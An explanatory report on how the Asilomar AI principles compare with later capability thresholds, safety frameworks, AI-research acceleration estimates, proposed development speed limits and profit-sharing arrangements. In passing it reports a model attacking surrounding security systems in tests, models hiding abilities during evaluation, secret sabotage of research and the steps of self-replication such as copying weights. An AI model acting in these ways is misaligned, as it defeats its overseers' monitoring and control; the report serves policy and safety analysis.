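An American law would also not cover Chinese developers. Chinese state media attacked Amodei's proposal, and China Daily compared it to a club that drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. If the penalty doesn't apply to one of the two teams in the example, that team still gains by skipping its tests. The other team must then either test at a loss or pay the fine, and it will probably ask its government to lower the fine.

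## The principles on capability caution and catastrophic risk, and later capability thresholds

A law that penalised careless AI developers would have to define how much care each danger requires. Principle 5 refers only to "safety standards", which nobody had written. Principles 19, 20 and 21 come closer to an answer because they cover how capable AI might become and how much people should prepare for it. From 2023, AI companies addressed the same question with capability thresholds, which tie specific safeguards to specific dangerous abilities.

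### What the three principles ask for

Under principle 19, people "should avoid strong assumptions" about how capable AI can eventually become, because there is no consensus on the matter. This rule about forecasting allows people to expect AI progress to level off, as long as they do not rely entirely on being right. Read literally, it also applies to people who are certain that AI has no upper limit, because that is a strong assumption too. The rule depends on disagreement among experts, so it would no longer apply if they came to agree.

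The rule has some practical value. A company that assumed in 2017 that software would never find unknown security flaws without human help would have had no plan for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which found such flaws on its own in 2026.

According to Principle 20, advanced AI "could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth", and people should plan for it and manage it "with commensurate care and resources". Kay Firth-Butterfield supported this principle but told the Future of Life Institute that people are bad at long-term planning because "our civil systems don't encourage it".

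Principle 20 calls for resources commensurate with a change in the history of life, but it is hard to say how much money or staff that would be. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in late 2026 Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Six weeks is a long time in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But the principle gives no way to tell whether 100 people are enough or only a tenth of what the work requires.

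Principle 21 requires people to plan for and reduce all the risks that AI creates, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", to a degree "commensurate with their expected impact". It is the only one of the three that uses "must", and the only one that someone could try to turn into a calculation.

### Expected impact as arithmetic

The phrase "expected impact" in principle 21 can be read in its everyday sense, as whatever impact someone anticipates. The principle is most precise when the phrase is read as in decision theory, where it means the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size.

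Suppose a company's AI system creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills 10 million people and a 10 per cent chance of one that kills 100,000.

- First risk: 0.001 × 10,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths
- Second risk: 0.1 × 100,000 = 10,000 expected deaths

The company should therefore put equal effort into both.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 can't be calculated from past accidents, because no AI accident has ever killed 10 million people. If experts' estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the expected deaths range from 1,000 to 100,000, and the first risk deserves between a tenth and ten times the effort that goes into the second. A manager could then justify spending a little or a lot under principle 21 by choosing which estimate to cite, so the principle gives no usable guidance when the uncertainty is this large.

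A defender could propose that the company average the estimates, but the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average of the two extremes is about 1 in 200, which gives 50,500 expected deaths. The geometric average, which many people find more natural for figures that differ by factors of ten, is 1 in 1,000, which gives 10,000. Decision theory favours the ordinary average, weighted by how credible each estimate is, but someone has to justify the weights, and the experts disagree about those too.

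Even with exact probabilities, following principle 21 could mean spending money poorly, because the principle matches effort to the size of a risk and ignores how much the effort achieves. Suppose a certain sum would halve the first risk but reduce the second only from 10 to 9.9 per cent. It would prevent 5,000 expected deaths if spent on the first and only 100 if spent on the second, yet under the principle both risks would get equal effort.

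Counting expected deaths gives existential risks no special weight, despite the word "especially" in the principle. A 1-in-800,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive also comes to 10,000 expected deaths. Existential risks get extra weight only if the company also counts the people who would never be born as a result, and the signers of the principles did not agree on whether to do that.

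Anthropic still reasons in these terms. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes among its main claims that the "expected harm" from known misalignment (a model acting on goals its developers did not intend) is "low", and that severe misalignment of a kind nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". The main claims do not give the numbers that the calculation above needs.

### What a capability threshold adds

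Toby Walsh called the Asilomar principles "just a start", as Conn reported in *How Smart Can AI Get?* (2017). A capability threshold goes further than principle 21 by naming a harm, providing for a test, defining the result that triggers action and requiring a particular response. The table compares the principle with one threshold from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and one from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

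| | Principle 21 | OpenAI: Critical level for cybersecurity | Anthropic: known types of chemical and biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Any risk from AI, especially a catastrophic one | Attacks on well-defended computer systems | Mass-casualty attacks by people with basic technical training |
| Test | None | Benchmarks and assessments by experts | Evaluations by Anthropic, not fixed in advance |
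| Trigger | None | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many such systems without human help | The model can "significantly help" such people make or obtain a weapon and use it |
| Response | Effort in proportion to expected impact | Safeguards during development as well as before release | Filters on the model's answers, limits on who is exempt from them, protection against theft |

The main advantage of capability thresholds is that testers can examine what a model can do, whereas nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Both accidents in the example above would do far more harm than that, so the company could start testing without first settling the hundredfold difference in their probabilities. It has to consider probability later,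 when it judges whether its safeguards have made the risk small enough.

A series of thresholds can also call for stronger precautions as the danger grows. Anthropic's second threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a team that has millions of dollars and includes recent PhDs could use the model in place of a specialist whose skills only a few hundred people in the world have. Anthropic recommends that every developer secure such a model even against well-funded attackers. For the lower threshold, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft.

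Thresholds cover fewer dangers than principle 21, however. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the risk is measurable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The company has a separate group of risks for further research, which includes models that copy themselves without permission and models that hide their abilities during tests. Principle 21 applies to such risks whether or not anyone has a test for them.

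### How OpenAI applied its framework to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical level, it must also have adequate safeguards during development, even if it never intends to release the model.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit "zero-day" flaws (those unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

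Early tests and expert assessments of Astra led OpenAI to conclude on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, as it announced the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. This response is close in spirit to principle 19, because OpenAI did not assume that the model's abilities fell below the Critical level.

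OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring software that checks a model's internal activity at every step and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it covered.

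Further tests removed most of the doubt. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra did much better on these than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-day flaws that nobody had asked it to find. In a separate expert-led assessment, it attacked a well-protected web browser and was able to run commands on the host computer. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level.

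OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards covered both misuse by criminals and harmful actions the model might take on its own. In one test set, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company judged these and other safeguards sufficient and released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

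The framework led OpenAI to hold up profitable work for several weeks, although the Hugging Face break-in also contributed to the delay and was probably the main reason for the two-week training pause. The case also shows that "Critical" doesn't mean "prohibited". OpenAI wrote the definition, ran most of the tests and decided that the remaining risk was acceptable.

That last decision is the least specific part of the procedure. Astra failed to refuse 8.5 per cent of the requests in the test set, and although other safeguards might have caught them, the framework does not specify how many failures are too many. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already objected that the 2025 version's sections on safeguards set no level of assurance and that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment". "Sufficiently minimized" leaves OpenAI almost as much discretion as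 "commensurate" did in 2017, but OpenAI now has to exercise that discretion at a defined moment and explain the result in public.

### From the first frameworks to the current ones

Anthropic published the first of these policies on 19 September 2023. The company promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The safeguards were grouped into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more dangerous models.

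OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It had four risk levels, from Low to Critical, and OpenAI promised to stop developing any model that remained at Critical after safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI dropped the two lower levels, which had required little. The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that they were still useful because they made it easier to compare the danger of different models.

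Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The first version set thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The company planned "early warning" tests that a model would fail before it reached a dangerous level, which would give engineers time to prepare safeguards. It aimed to repeat the tests whenever the effective computing power behind its models had grown sixfold.

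A few days later, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

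The Seoul text is stricter than principle 21 because the companies signed as organisations, accepted a deadline and agreed in advance to a possible halt. But the commitments were voluntary, and each company could choose its own thresholds, even ones so high that no model would reach them for years.

The frameworks have changed often since then. Google DeepMind's third version, published in September 2025, added a "harmful manipulation" threshold for models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Outsiders can hardly hold a company to a threshold that may change in the next version, although policies should change as companies learn more about their models.

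The latest Anthropic version is also less specific than its predecessors in one important respect. It separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the recommendations no longer rely on AI Safety Levels. Instead, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models are safe, and would prefer third parties to judge these arguments. It says that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may disagree widely about what a good assessment is. Such disagreements have already occurred. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit testing group, thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's threshold for AI research in July.

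OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. In August it was rewriting its framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI also trains its frontier models without live internet access. These rules cover the period before release much better than a single test at the end would. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

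### Links to Asilomar and other sources

None of the frameworks has a known documented link to the 2017 principles.

| Text | Link to the Asilomar principles | Other sources that its authors named |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Similarity | Biosafety levels |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Similarity | None for its thresholds in the Astra announcements, apart from its own 2023 version |
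| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Similarity | The wider discussion of "responsible capability scaling" |
| Seoul commitments | Similarity | None known for the thresholds |

The closest match in wording is between Anthropic's aim of "proportional" risk governance and the "commensurate" efforts of principle 21. This is weak evidence of a connection, because proportionality is a common idea in safety engineering. The California legislature's resolution contains the full text of all three principles, but it does not concern capability thresholds.

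The conference may have influenced later thresholds through the people who attended. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis all attended in 2017 and later led companies that adopted thresholds. But Amodei was already working on AI risk before the conference, and he dates his involvement to 2016 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). At most, the conference probably reinforced views that he and several other guests already held.

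Biosafety levels are a better-supported source for capability thresholds. When Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels in 2023, it described them as loosely modelled on the American government's four levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. At the first level, staff need only basic precautions because they work with microbes that rarely make healthy people ill. At the fourth, they work with viruses such as Ebola in sealed laboratories, often in suits with their own air supply. Each level combines a category of danger with required equipment and practices, much as a capability threshold does.

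These levels are connected to the earlier Asilomar meeting, the biologists' meeting of 1975. The American guidelines that followed it set out four levels of physical containment, matched to the estimated risk of an experiment. The current biosafety levels grew partly out of those guidelines and partly out of older classifications of germs by how dangerous they are.

The comparison with laboratories works less well for the timing of precautions. A laboratory usually knows which virus it is about to receive and can prepare the right room, but an AI developer finds out what a model can do by testing it during or after training, when someone could already steal it.

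## The recursive self-improvement principle and limits on AI research by AI

Developers use their AI models to build new ones, and each new model may be better at that job than the last. Principle 22, "Recursive Self-Improvement", addresses this loop. The text published by the Future of Life Institute requires "strict safety and control measures" for "AI systems designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that "could lead to rapidly increasing quality or quantity".

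### I. J. Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought people would never need to invent anything else, as long as the first such machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

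How fast this would go depends on whether improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first machine needs 12 months to design its successor, and every new machine works twice as fast as the one before. If each design takes the same amount of work, the generations take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and any number of them would fit into two years. If each design takes twice as much work as the last, every generation takes 12 months and progress does not speed up. Good's argument does not settle which case is closer to the truth, and researchers still disagree.

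### The gap left by "designed to"

"Quality" in principle 22 means more capable systems, and "quantity" means more copies of them. If a program and each of its copies copied themselves once a week, there would be more than 1,000 copies after ten weeks, given enough computers, even if none was more capable than the original. The word "could" makes the principle preventive, because it requires controls before any rapid growth happens.

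The biggest weakness of principle 22 is the word "designed". Anthropic sells its model Claude for general use, from drafting letters to writing software. By May 2026 Claude had also written more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its own systems, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*, and the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Although nobody designed Claude to improve itself, it helps to build the next Claude, which is the effect that principle 22 seems meant to guard against.

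Anthropic can truthfully say that it trains Claude to program well for its customers, although a defender of the wording could reply that the company also knows its own researchers will use that skill. The principle fits OpenAI's plans better. OpenAI is working towards an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and such a system would have AI research as its purpose.

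Replacing "designed to" with "used to" would close the gap, but the principle would cover almost any software in a laboratory, including spelling checkers. A workable rule has to set a threshold for how much the software helps.

### Self-replication

The same wording leaves an even wider gap for self-replication. Hardly anyone tries to design an AI model that spreads by itself, but a general model that can program and use cloud services already has many of the skills needed to do so.

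The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured these skills separately in RepliBench, a set of tests it published in April 2025. To spread on its own, a model would have to obtain money or computing power, copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from its developer's servers, install them elsewhere and keep the copies running. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 groups when given the hardest versions. Models could rent computers from cloud companies and write programs that spread, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up lasting copies. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

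The institute later reported that success rates on such tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. Passing separate tests is easier than completing the whole sequence. A model with an independent 60 per cent chance of passing each of four stages would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time, although a model that can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once.

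These results are more than a year old and probably understate what current models can do. For example, GPT-6 Astra's ability to break into well-protected systems would help a model steal its own weights. OpenAI has no threshold for self-replication, so principle 22 is broader than the company's framework in this respect.

### How companies define AI research thresholds

Companies have gone further on the "quality" half of the principle. The table shows the AI research thresholds in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework and the Anthropic policy in force in 2026.

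| Company and level | What it measures | Level that counts | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help that a model gives to OpenAI's researchers | As useful as a strong mid-career research engineer assisting each of them, compared with 2024 | Protection of the model against theft |
| OpenAI, Critical | Automation of research, or its pace | An AI research scientist better than human ones, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
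| Anthropic | Pace at which AI capabilities improve with AI's help | Twice the earlier pace | A "strong argument" that the models are safe, as a recommendation to all developers |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Pace of AI progress | Substantially faster than in the past | Protection against theft; a safety case before large-scale use inside the company |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Work a model can do alone | All the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at similar cost | Stronger protection against theft; a safety case as above |

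None of these thresholds depends on what a model was designed to do, so they avoid the main gap in principle 22. Two of them also quantify "rapidly", but their numbers are far apart. Measured by pace alone, a company that tripled its rate of progress would be well past Anthropic's threshold and well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

A threshold based on full automation can also come too late, because research may speed up greatly while people still do part of it. The non-profit testing group METR raised this problem in May 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

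### Two years' progress in one

METR then made a much closer check, studying internal data at Anthropic and holding about 15 interviews between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

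If a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on an index of test scores and gained 19 last year, the company made 1.9 years of progress at its old rate in one year. METR found a ratio of 1.9 on Anthropic's own index, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Explaining the extra 9 points is harder. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, or 7.2 points in this example. Without the other 1.8 points, the pace would have been 1.72 times the old one, so AI alone would not have doubled it. With the same share, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.24 times the old one if the true acceleration was 1.3 times, and to 2.6 times if it was 3 times. Whether AI has doubled the pace of research therefore depends on two uncertain numbers, the total acceleration and AI's share of it, and METR called its estimate of the share a rough judgement.

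The share is hard to estimate because nobody can observe how the same work at Anthropic would have gone without Claude. The company may have had better ideas or hired better people over the same period. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

The ratio of 1.9 is open to doubt. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explained that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Either Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models are less tuned to tests than its rivals' models.

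In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. If AI did half the work of a project 12 times faster but did not speed up the other half, such as waiting for a training run to finish, the project would take 13/24 of the original time, a speed-up of only about 1.85 times.

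METR saw no sign of bottlenecks serious enough to prevent further progress over the next 12 months, which bears on the question Good left open. METR was not confident about this because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that a full account of what was driving the speed-up might give other developers "a roadmap", and admitted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. His reason is serious, since publishing the evidence could speed up the process that worries METR. But the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement and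 on Anthropic's willingness to give METR access.

Testing only public models gives a less complete picture. Anthropic had earlier estimated an acceleration of 1.7, which rose to 1.9 when METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, had not expected the result to surprise so many people. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, examined public models for METR and found that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

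### Anthropic's changing answer

Anthropic has an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index measures who does the work, not how fast research is moving, so Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks in a project even if a shortage of computers was delaying it.

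Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. With error margins this wide, the difference between 1.97 and 2 isn't meaningful, and "roughly two" would have been a more informative description.

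Anthropic had warned in a stock market filing that it might soon meet the threshold, and on 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models". A document from the previous day had concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not itself meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

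The two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. The second is closer to principle 22, which covers what "could lead to" rapid growth. Judging by expected models is also more cautious than waiting for a year of data, because the research would already have sped up by then. But it makes the threshold more like a forecast than a test, so two honest companies in the same position could reach different answers.

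### Amodei's proposed speed limit

Dario Amodei outlined five elements of a possible law in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 30 November 2026. The fourth is a speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, by which he means a model building its successor with no human involvement. He thinks today's models cannot do this but models in the near future might.

Under his proposal, a company that had trained a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make later models more capable, and a regulator could extend the wait. Meanwhile, the company could still use its older models for research. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day version, which might grow longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Safety research is exempt.

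Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is apt because the wait slows research only a little while progress is gradual, but much more if an intelligence explosion begins. If a new model makes research 10 per cent faster than the old one did, a company that works with the old model for 14 days loses a little over one day, and a 60-day wait loses it between five and six. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the company loses 7 days in a 14-day wait and 30 days in a 60-day wait.

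It would also need to define "new model", because developers save many versions of a model during training and could start using one before training officially ends. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post published 19 days before Amodei's essay, offers a possible answer. The developer would register a digital fingerprint of each version with an auditor, and could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90.

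Anthropic has separately delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. The company wants time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. It has also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it is better at detecting misuse, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported.

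### Replies to the speed limit

Some critics thought the waits were far too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested them in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are longer than the waits because slower research holds back every later AI model, but they are modest because the AI model a company may use during the wait is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but his own mechanism would provide about a third of a year.

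The mathematician Häggström (2026) was harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. After reading the new essay, he thought 85 was more accurate than 50. Even if six more generations of Claude followed once self-improvement took off, which he considered optimistic, a 14-day wait for each would total only 84 days.

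These objections are strong if the wait is meant only to gain time before superintelligence arrives. It is also meant to let people examine a model before it helps build its successor. If a model were secretly sabotaging research, 14 days of testing might reveal it before the damage carried over to the next model. But Anthropic has not shown that 14 days is long enough to find such behaviour, and testers may need longer as models become better at hiding it.

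Other critics objected to the regulation itself. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, warned that Amodei had considered how to control AI but not how to control the officials in charge of the limit. He also expected the largest companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker. The second concern is less convincing for this rule, because a start-up that does not train frontier models would not have to wait.

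The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus had dismissed Anthropic's June call for a possible slowdown as "cost-free" rhetoric before its stock market flotation. That description fits the 14-day wait, which probably costs the company very little at present, better than it fits the delay in pretraining, which postpones a product that Anthropic could sell.

### Links to principle 22

The speed limit is a specific example of the "strict" control that principle 22 calls for, and it applies to any frontier model a company uses for such research, whatever the model was designed to do. Neither the speed limit nor the companies' AI research thresholds have a known documented link to the principle. Amodei attended the Asilomar conference, but his proposal more closely resembles recent work by AI safety researchers. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*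 proposes "AI development speed limits" as part of companies' own policies. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* briefly discussed a far stricter version, under which only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier could assist with AI research. These are also only similarities, and Amodei may have arrived at the idea independently.

The clearest documented link is still the resolution *California ACR 96*, which quotes principle 22 in full but does not require any developer to wait.

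## The shared-benefit and common-good principles and later promises to share gains

If AI speeds up its own development, the companies that own it could become extremely rich and powerful. Three Asilomar principles concern who should gain. The Future of Life Institute gives them as follows:

- Principle 14, "Shared Benefit": "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible."
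- Principle 15, "Shared Prosperity": The wealth that AI creates "should be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity."
- Principle 23, "Common Good": Developers should build superintelligence only to serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and to benefit "all humanity rather than one state or organization".

### Access, wealth and purpose

Principle 14 is about access to AI and what people gain from using it, and Principle 15 is about sharing the wealth AI creates. Principle 23 is about why, and for whom, developers build superintelligence, so it applies before there are any gains to share.

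A company can satisfy one principle and fail another. A free chatbot that helps a billion people fits principle 14 even if a few shareholders keep all the profit. A company that sold its AI only to banks but gave its profits to the world's poor would fit principle 15 much better than principle 14. The Future of Life Institute's *GDC submission*, written for a UN agreement on digital technology, combines the two principles under the heading "shared benefit and prosperity".

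None of the three principles specifies who pays, how much or when. A company could claim to follow principle 15 by giving away half of this year's profits or by planning to give away one per cent in 2060. The Future of Life Institute asked readers of its discussion article *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* how to stop the benefits from staying with a handful of developers. AI companies later gave several different answers.

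### OpenAI's founding purpose and profit cap

In December 2015, 13 months before the Asilomar conference, OpenAI (2015) announced its founding as a non-profit that aimed "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders". This promise to share gains therefore can't have come from the Asilomar principles. It could have influenced them, since OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever attended the conference, but there is no evidence that it did.

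OpenAI's page no longer includes the word "safely" in its sentence on distributing AI. A copy in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) and a quotation in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both give the wording "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The page now ends the sentence with "as possible". Principle 14 has no safety condition either, although wide access and safety can conflict. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). In June, Anthropic released a similar model with extra safeguards to the public but kept the original limited to selected partners.

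In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the non-profit, to raise billions of dollars for computing power and staff. Investors and employees could earn only a limited return. OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned everything above that to the non-profit (OpenAI, 2019).

TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, for which the cap would take effect only after $1 billion in returns. If the investment returned $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would receive $4 billion. If it returned $400 million, or 40 times the original sum, the investor would keep everything.

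OpenAI's cap specified who would give up money, how much and when, which principle 15 leaves open. Once investors' returns reached the cap, everything above it would go to the non-profit. (The Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal for companies to promise in advance to give away part of any extreme profits, is based on a similar idea.) Investors and employees also signed agreements that put OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of aims, ahead of their financial interests. Directors who held a stake could not vote on payouts.

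The arrangement was easier to change than it looked. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and warned that it might update the structure "as the world changes". According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, the press reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, but OpenAI had not acknowledged the increase. At that rate, a $1 billion cap would reach about $6.2 billion after ten years.

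### The restructuring of 2025

OpenAI replaced the cap in October 2025. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, Altman had said the cap made sense when one dominant project seemed likely to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI also faced pressure from investors, who could reportedly reclaim tens of billions of dollars if it did not remove the non-profit's control by certain deadlines.

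The for-profit became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of its ordinary shares, worth about $130 billion at the time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. The foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, the company would then be worth over $5 trillion.

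The table applies the old and new arrangements to the $10 million example. It assumes that every investor's return was capped at 100 times the investment, and it leaves out the warrant.

| Total return | Non-profit's part under the cap | Non-profit's part with a 26 per cent stake |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | Nothing | $104 million |
| $1 billion | Nothing | $260 million |
| $1.5 billion | $500 million | $390 million |
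| $5 billion | $4 billion | $1.3 billion |

The two results are equal at about $1.35 billion, or 135 times the investment. Later investors were supposed to have lower caps, and a cap of 20 times would lower that point to about 27 times the investment. The foundation therefore does better with the stake if OpenAI is moderately successful, and much worse if its profits are enormous. The cap was meant for enormous profits, since OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff.

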